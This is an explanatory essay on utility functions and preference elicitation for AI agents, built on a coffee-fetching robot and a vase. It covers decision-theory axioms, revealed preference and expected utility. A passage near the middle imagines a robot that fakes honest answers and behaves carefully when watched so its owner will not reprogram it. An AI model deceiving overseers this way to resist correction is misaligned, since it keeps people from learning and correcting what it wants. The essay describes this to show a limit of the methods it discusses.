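# Utility functions for AI agents: what it means to have preferences over world states

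## Agents, outcomes and preferences: the basic notions

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes an agent prefers. Economists and philosophers developed the idea for human choice, and AI safety researchers use it to describe what an artificial agent is trying to bring about. An AI system has a utility function over world states if its preferences between possible world states fit a single numerical scale. Some sets of preferences don't fit any such scale, so a system can have preferences without having a utility function.

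Suppose an office robot has to fetch coffee from the kitchen and may knock over a vase on the way. A similar example appears in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), where a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase of water in its path. The coffee errand has four possible outcomes: the robot delivers the coffee or fails to, and in either case the vase is left intact or broken.

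| | Vase whole | Vase broken |
|---|---|---|
| **Coffee** | A | B |
| **No coffee** | C | D |

Each of the four is a *world state*, a description of everything about the world at a given time that matters to the agent. It omits the colour of the carpet because we assume the robot does not care about it. Thoma's *Decision Theory* reports a test from the philosopher James M. Joyce for whether a description leaves out too much. If the agent would strictly prefer the outcome with some further circumstance to the same outcome without it, the description should mention that circumstance. By this test, "coffee" alone is enough for a robot that cares only about coffee, but not for one that also cares about the vase.

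An *outcome* is whatever the agent has preferences over. Here the outcomes are the four world states, though they could also be whole histories, including the route the robot took. An *option* is something the agent can choose, such as the left corridor, the right corridor or staying at its dock. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) reserves the word *agent* for entities capable of deliberation and action, usually people. The robot is an agent in a weaker sense, in that it has options and its software selects among them.

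### Ranking the four outcomes

A preference is an agent's comparison between things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) distinguishes preferences from judgements about a single thing ("coffee is good") and from impersonal claims ("A is better than B"). For example, a badly built robot could prefer B to A even if everyone in the office thought A was better.

Decision theorists usually start from *weak preference*. Write X ≽ Y when the agent ranks X at least as high as Y. Two further relations follow from it:

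- *Strict preference*, X ≻ Y: X ≽ Y holds and Y ≽ X does not.
- *Indifference*, X ~ Y: both X ≽ Y and Y ≽ X hold, so the agent ranks the two exactly level.

A careful robot has the ranking A ≻ C ≻ B ≻ D. It would rather come back empty-handed than break the vase, but if the vase is going to break anyway, it would rather bring coffee. A coffee-only robot has the ranking A ~ B ≻ C ~ D, so the vase makes no difference to how it ranks outcomes. A designer can produce this second ranking by accident. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a paper on simple test environments for AI agents, points out that an objective that covers only moving a box may implicitly express indifference to a vase by leaving it out.

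Either ranking must satisfy two conditions to count as one. The first, *completeness*, requires that for every pair of outcomes, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. The four outcomes form six pairs. A robot that values both coffee and an intact vase can easily rank five of them, because one outcome in each pair is at least as good on both counts and better on one. Only in comparing B with C must it weigh coffee against the vase. If it neither prefers one of these two outcomes nor is indifferent between them, its preferences are incomplete.

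Completeness is a more demanding requirement when the options are hard to compare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory gives the example of choosing between two more people learning to read and two more people reaching the age of sixty, which is much harder than comparing investment portfolios. How demanding completeness is also depends on what "prefers" means. If a preference is just a disposition to choose, completeness holds automatically whenever the agent must choose something. Most philosophers instead take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice, and an agent may not have made that judgement.

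*Transitivity* requires that if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers X to Z (and likewise for weak preference). A robot that prefers A to C, C to B and B to A violates it. If a robot strictly prefers one outcome in each of the six pairs, there are 2⁶ = 64 possible sets of preferences. Transitivity rules out 40 of them, leaving the 24 that rank the outcomes from best to worst.

With just these four outcomes, a robot would need an odd design to have cyclic preferences, because any robot that consistently favours coffee and intact vases will rank A first and D last. Cycles can arise more easily when outcomes differ in more ways. Suppose someone choosing among three cars focuses mainly on speed when comparing the first with the second, on safety when comparing the second with the third, and on beauty when comparing the first with the third. They might prefer the first to the second,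 the second to the third, and the third to the first. Some philosophers conclude that transitivity can fail here without any irrationality. John Broome disagrees. He argues that the desirability of a fully specified option should not depend on what it is compared with, and that if the comparison itself matters to the agent, the description of the option should include it.

When both conditions hold, numbers can summarise the ranking. For a finite set of outcomes there is a function *u* such that

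u(X) ≥ u(Y) if and only if X ≽ Y

exactly when the preferences are complete and transitive. This *u* is a utility function. For the careful robot, one such function gives A, C, B and D the values 4, 3, 2 and 1. The values 100, 7, 6 and −50 do equally well, because so far the numbers record only the order. The coffee-only robot needs just two values, say 1 for A and B and 0 for C and D. The circular robot has no such function, since u(A) would have to be greater than u(C), u(C) greater than u(B), and u(B) greater than u(A).

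### From outcomes to actions

The robot can choose a corridor but cannot choose A directly, because the result also depends on where the vase is. Since Leonard Savage's work in the 1950s, decision theorists have usually laid out such problems in a table, with a row for each action and a column for each possible state of the things outside the agent's control.

| | Vase in the left corridor | Vase in the right corridor |
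|---|---|---|
| **Go left** | B | A |
| **Go right** | A | B |
| **Stay at the dock** | C | C |

(Savage called the columns "states of the world". They are not world states in the sense used for A to D, which he would have called outcomes. To keep the table small, it also assumes that a robot which meets the vase always breaks it.)

Suppose the careful robot is certain that the vase stands in the right-hand corridor, so it goes left. Its preference for going left derives from its ranking of A above B and its belief about where each corridor leads. If it believed instead that the vase was in the left-hand corridor, it would prefer going right, but it would still rank A above B. If its belief is false because a cleaner moved the vase overnight, the robot goes left and ends up in B, but this does not mean that it prefers B to A.

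An observer can therefore learn little about a robot's preferences from a single trip. A robot that cares only about coffee might also go left, since both corridors lead to coffee. A robot that wants the vase broken might go left too, if it believes the vase is there. To infer an agent's preferences from its behavior, an observer needs some idea of what the agent believes.

The table also shows a limit of the bare ranking. If the careful robot does not know where the vase is, each corridor carries some chance of A and some chance of B, while staying at the dock gives C for sure. The ranking A ≻ C ≻ B is not enough to decide whether the robot should go. The decision also depends on how likely a breakage is and on how much worse B is than C, relative to how much better A is than C, and a ranking does not include the sizes of these differences.

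### What utility is not

The word "utility" has older meanings, and some of them still cause confusion.

Money was the first candidate for what an agent should maximise. As Thoma recounts, when Fermat and Pascal corresponded about gambling in 1654, they assumed that a gambler should maximise average winnings. Nicolas Bernoulli found a game that makes this look absurd. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the prize starts at $2 and doubles with every tails. The average payout is infinite, because each possible toss adds $1 to it, yet most people would pay only a small sum to play. Daniel Bernoulli and Gabriel Cramer independently proposed that people should maximise expected utility instead, partly because a given sum seems to bring less satisfaction to someone who already has a lot of money.

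The early utilitarians Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill understood utility as pleasure and the absence of pain. Thoma points out that if rationality means maximising one's own pleasure, nobody could ever rationally make someone else happier at their own expense. The economist Vilfredo Pareto argued that nobody had an accurate way to measure pleasure, so social scientists should stick to comparisons. This reversed the order of explanation. On the modern view, X gets a higher number because a person prefers it, rather than being preferred because it yields more utility. So a 4 for outcome A does not imply that the robot enjoys delivering coffee, or that it feels anything.

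An agent can have a utility function without being a utilitarian. Utilitarianism is a moral theory about promoting everyone's wellbeing, but a robot that ranks D highest, and so wants the office to have neither coffee nor a vase, also has a valid utility function. The robot's 4 and its owner's 4 have no common unit, so we cannot add utilities across agents without further assumptions. Two people may both rank a holiday in Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam, and accept exactly the same gambles between them, even though one would love Cardiff and the other would find it only the least bad option.

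In AI, the most important confusion to avoid is between utility and *reward*, the score that a training procedure gives an AI's behaviour. The procedure adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A utility function, if the trained system has one, describes what that system prefers.

The two can differ because training scores behaviour only in the situations it includes. Suppose the vase stood in the right corridor in every training run. A robot that wants coffee and an intact vase would earn full reward by going left. So would a robot that only wanted to take the left corridor, provided it picked up the coffee on the way. Their scores would be the same, but we could tell them apart by moving the vase. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contains a formal version of the point: if a training environment is ambiguous between two goals, training may produce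 an agent that keeps its abilities in new situations but pursues the unintended goal. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an actual case in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) examines what agents end up preferring in cases that the reward never covered, using 108 small agents in simulated mazes. Each agent learned to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, earning +1 for reaching it and losing 0.1 for every other step. Most of the agents then went through a second stage of training, usually with a different goal object. Afterwards, Brown and Young put each agent in mazes with two objects,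 ran 100 trials for each of 276 pairings, and recorded which object the agent reached first. Some of the objects had colours or shapes that no agent had met in training.

The agents mostly behaved consistently here, although nothing in the reward required it. Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each agent. In 89.73% of the pairs held back from the fitting, these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. The scores did not depend only on the latest reward. Shape generally counted for more than colour, and features of the first goal kept some of their value after training on the second. These are toy agents, and we can probably infer little about larger systems from the percentage itself. Still, the experiment is fairly direct evidence that training can leave an agent with a roughly orderly ranking that its reward did not specify.

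### Three things people mean by "has a utility function"

Someone who says that the careful robot has the utility function 4, 3, 2, 1 may be making any of three claims. The weakest is that the robot chooses as if it were maximising those numbers. A stronger claim is that the function explains the robot's behaviour better than any alternative, such as a habit of turning left. The strongest is that something inside the robot computes these values, or equivalent ones, and uses them to choose.

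Philosophers have a related disagreement about people. Thoma calls a view of utility *constructivist* if it treats utilities as a convenient way to represent preferences, and *realist* if it treats them as measuring something psychological, such as strength of desire. On a constructivist view, an agent with circular preferences has no utility function, whereas a realist can hold that the agent has utilities but is failing to act on them.

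## Finding a ranking by asking hypothetical choices

A more direct way to learn what the robot prefers is to offer it two outcomes and let it pick one, on the understanding that whichever it picks will happen. The robot does not have to go anywhere, and nothing else depends on its answer. The questioner records the answer and offers more pairs until there are enough answers to rank all the outcomes.

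Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, define a person's preferences as the answers she would give to a long questionnaire. For every pair of alternatives, she must say whether she prefers one, prefers the other, or finds them equally desirable. She need never have seen the questionnaire, so her preferences can cover things she will never get to choose, such as what she would have done had she lived 3,000 years ago.

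For the four outcomes of the coffee errand there are six questions.

| Question | Careful robot's answer |
|---|---|
| A (coffee, vase whole) or B (coffee, vase broken)? | A |
| A or C (no coffee, vase whole)? | A |
| A or D (no coffee, vase broken)? | A |
| B or C? | C |
| B or D? | B |
| C or D? | C |

The robot picks A three times, C twice, B once and D never, which gives the ranking A ≻ C ≻ B ≻ D.

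### Asking every pair, or sorting

Asking about every pair of n outcomes takes n(n − 1)/2 questions, which is 4,950 for 100 outcomes and 499,500 for 1,000. Treating the task as a sorting problem takes far fewer. Merge sort, which sorts small groups and then combines them, needs at most 573 questions for 100 outcomes and 8,977 for 1,000. The number grows roughly in proportion to n log n.

Transitivity makes this saving possible. Suppose the questioner starts with "A or B?" and "C or D?", and the careful robot picks A and C. This gives two short lists, A above B and C above D. To merge them, the questioner repeatedly compares the top remaining item of each list. The robot picks A over C, C over B, and then B over D. The result is A, C, B, D after five questions. The questioner never has to ask "A or D?", because A is above C and C is above D.

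This shortcut fails for the circular robot of the previous section, which prefers A to C, C to B and B to A, because sorting produces a ranking whether or not the agent has one. Suppose the robot also ranks D last. It answers the opening questions, "A or B?" and "C or D?", with B and C. In the merging stage it picks C over B, then B over D, then A over D, which gives the ranking C, B, A, D. This puts C above A, although the robot prefers A to C. If the questioner had opened with "A or C?" and "B or D?" instead, the ranking would have been B, A, C, D.

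Asking all six questions reveals the problem. The circular robot picks A, B and C twice each, whereas a robot with strict and transitive preferences would pick the four outcomes 3, 2, 1 and 0 times. With more outcomes, the questioner can check every set of three outcomes for a violation of transitivity. A compromise that needs fewer questions is to sort first and then ask about a random sample of the pairs that the sort skipped.

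Passing the full test is weak evidence when there are only four outcomes. A robot that answered by tossing a coin would give transitive answers three times in eight. With nine outcomes and 36 questions, its chance of passing falls to about 1 in 190,000.

It would also be a mistake to skip the test just because an agent seems sensibly built. Rubinstein, in *Lecture Notes in Microeconomic Theory*, describes someone who compares alternatives by majority vote among three considerations, each of which has an orderly ranking:

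- x, then y, then z
- y, then z, then x
- z, then x, then y

Two of the three prefer x to y, two prefer y to z, and two prefer z to x. A robot whose software took a vote among three modules could have cyclic preferences in the same way, even if no single module did.

### From answers to numbers

Suppose an agent has answered the question for every pair of outcomes, and its answers are complete and transitive. We can then build a utility function by counting. Let U(x) be the number of outcomes, including x itself, that the agent ranks no higher than x. For the careful robot, U(A) = 4, U(C) = 3, U(B) = 2 and U(D) = 1.

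To prove that this always works, we need to show that U(x) ≥ U(y) exactly when x ≽ y.

- Suppose that x ≽ y. Take any outcome z that counts towards U(y), so that y ≽ z. By transitivity x ≽ z, so z counts towards U(x) as well. Hence U(x) ≥ U(y).
- Suppose that x ≽ y does not hold. By completeness y ≽ x, so everything that counts towards U(x) also counts towards U(y), for the reason just given. But y counts towards U(y) and not towards U(x). Hence U(y) is larger than U(x) by at least one.

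Without completeness, the count can still produce numbers, but they may be misleading. If the agent had no view on how x and y compare, one of U(x) and U(y) would still be at least as large as the other, so the function would imply a comparison the agent had never made.

Osborne and Rubinstein construct the function differently. They give the lowest-ranked outcomes the number 1 and set them aside, then give the lowest of the remaining outcomes the number 2, and so on. For the coffee-only robot, which ranks A level with B and C level with D, this gives 1 to C and D and 2 to A and B. Counting gives 2 to C and D and 4 to A and B, and both functions are correct.

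Any relabelling of the utilities that keeps their order represents the same preferences. Let f be a strictly increasing function, one that gives a larger output for a larger input, such as cubing. Then f(U(x)) ≥ f(U(y)) exactly when U(x) ≥ U(y), which is exactly when x ≽ y. Economists call utility *ordinal* when only the order of the numbers matters. Comparing the sizes of the differences in utility between outcomes requires asking about gambles, which the next section covers.

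Sometimes the numbers contain more information than the ranking because the ranking was derived from them. Rubinstein gives the example of someone who prefers taller basketball players. Height in centimetres is a utility function for this person, but it also measures something besides their preferences. Similarly, a programmer who had written a scoring formula into the robot would know more than someone who could only learn its ranking from its answers.

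### Infinitely many outcomes

Counting no longer works if there are infinitely many outcomes, since the totals may be infinite too. A utility function still exists if the outcomes can be listed one after another, as the whole numbers can. Rubinstein proves this by going through the list and giving each outcome a number between −1 and 1. An outcome that ties with an earlier one gets the same number. Otherwise, it gets a number higher than those of all the earlier outcomes ranked below it and lower than those of all the earlier outcomes ranked above it. Such a number always exists, because there is another number between any two.

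Some sets are too large to list. Suppose the condition of the vase can be any real number from 0 (shattered) to 1 (perfect), and the cup can likewise be full to any degree from 0 to 1. A vase-first robot always prefers the outcome with the vase in better condition, and looks at the coffee only to break ties. Economists call such preferences *lexicographic*, because a dictionary orders words by their first letter and uses later letters only for ties. The vase-first robot's preferences are complete and transitive, but they have no utility function. The example comes from the economist Gérard Debreu, and the proof is short:

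1. For each condition of the vase, the robot prefers a full cup to an empty one. A utility function would therefore need a gap between the numbers for these two outcomes.
2. The gaps for different vase conditions cannot overlap, because the robot prefers a slightly better vase with an empty cup to a slightly worse vase with a full one.
3. Every gap contains at least one fraction, so there would have to be a different fraction for every real number between 0 and 1.
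4. Georg Cantor proved that there are more real numbers than fractions, so this is impossible.

Giving one consideration absolute priority does not always cause this problem. Osborne and Rubinstein imagine someone choosing among 2,000 cinema seats, in 40 rows of 50. She wants to sit as far back as possible and, within a row, as far to the left as possible. If the rows are numbered from the screen and the columns from the left, then 50 × row − column + 1 is a utility function for her, because moving back one row adds 50 and changing column adds or subtracts at most 49.

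Debreu's theorem of 1954 gives a condition that rules out cases like the vase-first robot. Preferences are *continuous* if, whenever an agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers every outcome close enough to X to every outcome close enough to Y. Debreu showed that on sets such as this range of vases and cups, complete, transitive and continuous preferences always have a continuous utility function. The vase-first robot's preferences are not continuous. It prefers a perfect vase and a full cup to a perfect vase and an empty cup, but if the vase next to the full cup has even the faintest scratch, it prefers the perfect vase and the empty cup.

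Continuity is sufficient but not necessary for a utility function to exist. Suppose a robot cares only about how many completely full cups it delivers. Its preferences jump at the moment a cup becomes full, so they are not continuous, but the number of full cups is still a utility function for the robot.

The theorem probably matters less to someone questioning an actual AI system than it does to economists. If the outcomes are descriptions in ordinary text, the questioner can list them all, for instance by length and then alphabetically, and will only ever ask a finite number of questions. The theorem is needed when a theorist models world states with continuous quantities such as temperature or position.

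### Why watching the agent is not enough

Economists have often hoped to avoid hypothetical questions and rely on what people actually choose. In 1938 Paul Samuelson complained that although modern economists had repudiated or ignored utility, their analysis still showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept". He proposed basing consumer theory on purchases instead, an approach that became known as *revealed preference*. Its central condition is that someone who buys one bundle of goods when they could have afforded another should not, on a different occasion, buy the second when they could have afforded the first. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* contrasts this approach with classical models, which derive choices from preferences. Revealed preference theory starts from choices and treats a preference ordering as a formal way of representing them.

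In *Not a behaviorist*, Moscati (2019) disputes the common view that the young Samuelson was a committed behaviourist who wanted to free economics from utility. According to Moscati, Samuelson was advocating an ordinal-utility approach by about mid-1938.

One limitation of observing the robot is that its behaviour only compares the options it has. In the corridor problem of the previous section, it can reach A, B or C but never D, so an observer could watch it for years without learning where it ranks D. This limitation is more serious for large outcomes, because nobody is going to let an AI system make a real choice between two futures for a country just to see which it picks.

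Another problem, raised in the previous section, is that behaviour depends on beliefs as well as preferences. We can compare the careful robot with a vandal robot that prefers B to A.

| | Careful robot | Vandal robot |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers | A to B | B to A |
| Believes the vase is in | the right corridor | the left corridor |
| Expects that going left leads to | A | B |
| Goes | left | left |
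| Answer to "A or B?" | A | B |

As long as the robots hold opposite beliefs, they will do the same thing every day, and a longer record of their routes will not help the observer distinguish them. The observer could tell them apart by showing both robots where the vase is, because they would then take different corridors.

A hypothetical question distinguishes the robots immediately because the choice is between A and B themselves rather than corridors that may lead to them, so the location of the vase no longer matters. The answer still depends on one belief, that the outcome the robot picks will happen. A robot that expected the questioner to do the opposite of what the robot chose might well give the opposite answer.

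Actual choices also happen at different times. Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955), in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, give the example of a Mr S., who is choosing between three academic jobs. He prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, and the associate professorship to an assistant professorship at $6,000, because the higher rank matters more to him than $500. But he prefers the assistant professorship to the full professorship, because the extra $1,000 outweighs the difference in rank. Together these choices look like a cycle, but he makes them one after another, so each could come from an orderly ranking that he held only briefly.

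Davidson and colleagues conclude that if a preference were just a particular choice, nobody could ever prove how a person ranked more than two alternatives. They find it more plausible to treat preferences as dispositions that last for some time. Choices are then evidence of a disposition, and so are statements such as "I prefer this card to that one", depending on the purpose. The timing problem is easier to handle with software than with Mr S, because an experimenter can restart the robot from the same saved copy before each question, so answering one question cannot affect its answer to the next.

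*Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (Sen, 1973) is a classic criticism of the attempt to replace preferences with choices. If choices define preferences, then by definition no one can choose something they do not prefer. But we need to be able to say that a robot with a jammed wheel went left even though it preferred to go right.

Economists who study choice also rely on hypothetical cases. Rubinstein defines an agent's behaviour as what it would do in every scenario we imagine it might face, including those it never faces. An observer sees only a small sample of this behaviour, usually one that somebody else chose, but a person asking hypothetical questions can choose the sample.

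### How far to trust the answers

The most thoroughly documented problem with asking is that answers change with the wording. Answers can also violate transitivity. Rubinstein gave 458 students a questionnaire about nine travel packages, each described by its city, price, food quality and lodging quality, with one question for each of the 36 pairs. Only 57 students, or 12%, gave answers with no violation of transitivity. Osborne and Rubinstein report a similar result from about 1,300 responses to a questionnaire of this kind, of which only 15% contained no violation. The median respondent violated transitivity in 6 of the 84 possible sets of three packages. Choosing by coin toss would produce 21 violations on average, so the answers were far from random.

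Many of the violations involved two descriptions of the same package. Both offered a weekend in Paris for $574 with a 4-star hotel and the same quality of food, but listed these features in a different order. Almost everyone said they were indifferent between the two. Yet about a quarter of the respondents violated transitivity when they compared each version with a third package.

A questioner can respond by asking about each pair several times, varying the order and wording of the outcomes. For Rubinstein, someone has preferences only if their answer to "x or y?" matches their answer to "y or x?", which excludes people who tend to favour whichever option comes first. If an agent's answer keeps changing with the wording, it probably has no firm preference between the outcomes themselves. Repeated asking seems like the right response, though it multiplies the number of questions.

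Rewording is also needed because transitivity is easy to achieve for bad reasons. Osborne and Rubinstein note that many of the consistent responses fit a simple principle, such as looking only at the price. A program that always picked the description that came first alphabetically would pass every test of transitivity, even with the options in swapped order, but its choices would change when the questioner rephrased the options.

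An agent's choice can also depend on which other options are available. In an example of Sen's, a polite guest takes nothing when there is one apple left in the bowl, but takes an apple when there are two. The guest chooses taking nothing over taking an apple in the first case and the reverse in the second, which violates the revealed preference condition. Pairwise questions would not detect this, because they never offer more than two options. Asked to choose between an apple and nothing, the guest would take nothing, and a utility function fitted to this answer would wrongly predict that the guest also takes nothing when there are two apples.

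Broome's reply to the example of the three cars works here too: the descriptions should distinguish taking the last apple from taking one of two. But this requires a judgement about what the guest cares about. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argues more generally that we can't tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the agent's objectives, values or norms. If so, the questioner needs some assumptions about what the agent cares about, because someone has to decide which differences between outcomes to mention before asking the first question.

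Another problem with hypothetical choices is that the agent gives up nothing by answering. A robot can say it would rather save a vase than deliver coffee without having to make that trade. The questioner can give the answers consequences by promising to pick one at random and carry it out, then setting up the real choice. This works for small and reversible outcomes. For larger ones, the questioner may only be able to check whether the agent's answers about small outcomes predict its behaviour, and hope that its answers about large ones are equally sincere.

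An agent with a reason to mislead is harder to deal with. Suppose the vandal robot expects its owner to reprogram it if the owner finds out what it wants. It can give the careful robot's six answers, and the questioner will then assign it the careful robot's utility function. Consistency checks will not expose the deception, because the false answers are as complete and transitive as honest ones, so the proof above applies to them too. Evidence has to come from elsewhere, for example from the robot's software or its behaviour when it believes nobody is watching. Observation is open to the same deception as questioning, since a robot that knows it is being watched can walk carefully around a vase. Researchers who put such questions to language models face the same difficulty.

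Finally, the agent may never have thought about the outcomes. Rubinstein's questionnaire does not allow answers such as "I have no opinion" or "I don't know what x is", so it can make an agent's preferences look complete when they are not (a later section discusses ties and refusals). Defenders of the method can reply that a disposition may exist before anyone tests it. A sugar lump is soluble even if it has never been in water, and a robot may likewise be disposed to pick C over B before anyone asks.

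This reply is convincing only if the disposition is reasonably stable. If fresh copies of the robot pick C over B however the questioner describes the two outcomes, we can reasonably say the robot preferred C all along. If some copies pick B because the questioner mentioned the coffee first, the questioner probably created the preference by asking.

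## Measuring strength of preference with gambles

A ranking is enough for choosing between outcomes that are guaranteed, but most of a robot's choices involve chance. Suppose a coffee-first robot ranks the four outcomes A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ D. It would rather break the vase than come back without coffee, but it prefers to avoid both. It can reach the kitchen by two routes. On the fast route it always gets the coffee but breaks the vase half the time, so the result is A or B with probability 0.5 each. On the careful route it never touches the vase but sometimes finds the kitchen closed, so the result is A with probability 0.7 and C with 0.3.

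Each route is a *lottery*, a gamble that yields each of several outcomes with a stated probability. The ranking does not settle which one the robot should take. The careful route has the better chance of A, but when it goes badly the robot gets C, which is worse than B. To weigh one against the other, decision theorists use *expected utility*, the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. Here it is for two sets of utilities with the same order:

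| A | B | C | D | Fast route | Careful route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.82 |

The fast route has the higher expected utility with the first set of values, and the careful route does with the second. If C is worth 0.4, the two routes are equal when B is worth 0.64. The choice therefore depends on how far B is below A and above C.

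The University of Toronto's *2534 Lecture 2* also uses coffee to show why a goal alone is not enough. A robot whose only goal is coffee has no guidance if there is no coffee or if it would have to wait thirty minutes for it. With a ranking that puts orange juice second and tea third, the robot can choose another drink when there is no coffee, but it still can't decide how likely coffee must be to be worth giving up a guaranteed orange juice.

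### The standard gamble

The usual solution is to ask the robot about gambles as well. To find B's utility, the questioner offers a choice between B for certain and a lottery that gives A with probability p and D otherwise. The robot takes the lottery if p is 1, because it prefers A to B, and takes B if p is 0. It should be indifferent at some value of p in between. The questioner sets U(A) = 1, U(D) = 0 and U(B) equal to that p.

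Setting p to the midpoint of the remaining interval each time finds B's value quickly. If the value is 0.7, the robot chooses B when p is 0.5, the lottery at 0.75, B at 0.625 and 0.6875, and the lottery at 0.71875. These five answers place the value between 0.6875 and 0.71875, and ten would narrow it to within a thousandth. The same procedure gives 0.4 for C. With 100 outcomes, asking ten questions about each outcome except the best and the worst takes 980 questions, compared with at most 573 to sort them.

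A low indifference point means that the robot would give up B for even a small chance of A, despite the large chance of D, so it can't value B much more than D. This interpretation assumes that the robot believes the stated probabilities. If it suspects that the questioner has rigged the draw, the result partly reflects that suspicion.

### Four axioms and a proof

These numbers may not predict the robot's choices between lotteries it has not yet seen. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that they will if the agent's preferences satisfy four axioms. The notation pX + (1 − p)Z means the lottery that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise. X and Z can be outcomes or further lotteries.

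The first two, *completeness* and *transitivity*, are the conditions for a ranking, now applied to lotteries as well as outcomes. The other two apply only to lotteries:

- *Continuity*: if X ≽ Y ≽ Z, there is some p for which the agent is indifferent between Y and pX + (1 − p)Z.
- *Independence*: for any Z and any p above 0, X ≽ Y if and only if pX + (1 − p)Z ≽ pY + (1 − p)Z.

Continuity guarantees that the standard gamble has some probability at which the robot is indifferent between the gamble and the sure outcome. Independence requires that if the robot prefers the fast route to the careful one, it still does after learning that the office may cancel the errand, with the same probability whichever route it picks.

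The proof replaces every outcome with a gamble between A and D. It also assumes that the agent treats a gamble over gambles as equivalent to the simple gamble with the same overall probabilities.

1. By continuity, every outcome has an indifference point. B is level with 0.7A + 0.3D, and C is level with 0.4A + 0.6D.
2. By independence, swapping an outcome inside a lottery for a gamble level with it leaves the robot indifferent. After the swap, the fast route gives A with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85 and D with probability 0.15. The careful route gives A with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.82 and D with probability 0.18.
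3. These two lotteries share a 0.82 chance of A and a 0.15 chance of D. In the remaining 0.03, the fast route gives A and the careful route gives D. The robot prefers A to D, so by independence it prefers the fast route.

The same steps work for any lottery L over outcomes O₁ to Oₙ. After the swaps, its chance of yielding A is

EU(L) = p₁U(O₁) + p₂U(O₂) + … + pₙU(Oₙ)

which is its expected utility. The 0.85 for the fast route is therefore a probability. The robot would be indifferent between that route and an 85% chance of A with a 15% chance of D.

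Conversely, any agent that maximises the expected value of some function satisfies all four axioms. Abram Demski, who lists the axioms on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, describes rational decision making in this sense as "best-average-case decision making". A later section covers whether rationality or competition would force a capable agent to satisfy the axioms.

The theorem does not imply that the robot calculates averages. Von Neumann and Morgenstern remarked that they had practically defined utility as the quantity for which taking an expected value is legitimate.

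### Which comparisons the numbers permit

Setting A at 1 and D at 0 was arbitrary. If U represents the agent's preferences between lotteries, so does aU + b, for any positive a and any b. For example, 4U + 1 gives A, B, C and D the values 5, 3.8, 2.6 and 1, and the fast route still has the higher expected utility, 4.4 to 4.28. Only changes of this form preserve the agent's preferences between all lotteries. Cubing the utilities was harmless when only their order mattered, but here it turns 0.7 into 0.343 and 0.4 into 0.064, which gives the careful route the higher expected utility, 0.719 to 0.672. Economists call utilities *cardinal* when they are fixed up to a positive scale and a shift. The Celsius and Fahrenheit temperature scales also differ only by a scale and a shift.

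Changing the scale doesn't affect comparisons between differences in utility. For example, B is halfway between A and C on both scales above, so the robot should be indifferent between B for certain and an even chance of A or C. The questioner hasn't asked about that gamble, so asking about it tests the axioms. If the robot will give up B only for a gamble with at least a 60% chance of A, no expected utility function fits all its answers.

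Ratios of the utilities themselves change with the scale. A's utility is 2.5 times C's on the first scale and about 1.9 times C's on the second. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory, an option has no absolute utility without further assumptions, because the method only places options relative to one another.

Comparisons between agents fail for the same reason. Suppose two robots have to take the same route. The coffee-first robot favours the fast route by 0.03. A second robot has the same ranking but assigns B a utility of 0.5, so it favours the careful route by 0.07. If we add up their utilities, the careful route has the higher total. But we can multiply all the coffee-first robot's utilities by ten without changing any of its preferences. It then favours the fast route by 0.3, and the fast route has the higher total.

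Setting every agent's best outcome at 1 and its worst at 0 assumes that the difference between the two matters equally to all agents, but their choices give no evidence for that.

Economists have also disputed whether these numbers measure strength of preference even for a single agent. A robot might put B at 0.7 because it thinks B is nearly as good as A or because it dislikes taking chances with D, and the standard gamble cannot distinguish these reasons. Quiggin (2002), in *Expected utility*, recounts that Leonard Savage warned against confusing the von Neumann–Morgenstern function with the older notion of "utility in riskless situations", and that Kenneth Arrow called cardinal utility under certainty "a meaningless concept". If they are right, "how much the robot prefers A to B" is shorthand for the gambles it would accept. That is enough to predict its choices under risk, but measuring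 how good the robot thinks B is, apart from its attitude to risk, requires another method.

### When nobody states the probabilities

The robot usually has to estimate for itself how likely the vase is to be in the left corridor. An observer who knew the robot's utilities could work out that estimate from its choices, and one who knew its beliefs could work out its utilities. It is hard to work out either without knowing the other, because the same choice can have opposite reasons, as when the careful robot and the vandal robot both went left.

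The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey found a way to measure strength of preference in his 1926 essay *Truth and Probability*. He imagined a questioner with "the power of the Almighty", who could offer someone a choice between entire possible courses of the world. The person's choices would reveal how they ranked these courses, but Ramsey pointed out that the ranking would give no meaning to the claim that two differences in value were equal. He therefore added offers whose outcomes depend on whether some proposition is true.

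**Finding a fair coin.** The questioner needs a proposition whose truth makes no difference to the robot in itself, which Ramsey called *ethically neutral*. Bradley (2004), in *Ramsey’s Representation Theorem*, suggests a dust storm on Mars. The robot chooses between "A if there is a storm, D if not" and "D if there is a storm, A if not". Suppose it is indifferent, although it prefers A to D. Its degree of belief b in the storm must then satisfy

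bU(A) + (1 − b)U(D) = bU(D) + (1 − b)U(A)

which is possible only if b = ½.

**Measuring utilities.** The questioner can now use the storm as a coin toss. If the robot is indifferent between "X if storm, W if not" and "Y if storm, Z if not", then U(X) − U(Y) = U(Z) − U(W). The questioner can look for an outcome with a utility halfway between those of A and D, then keep halving the intervals in the same way until the scale is fine enough.

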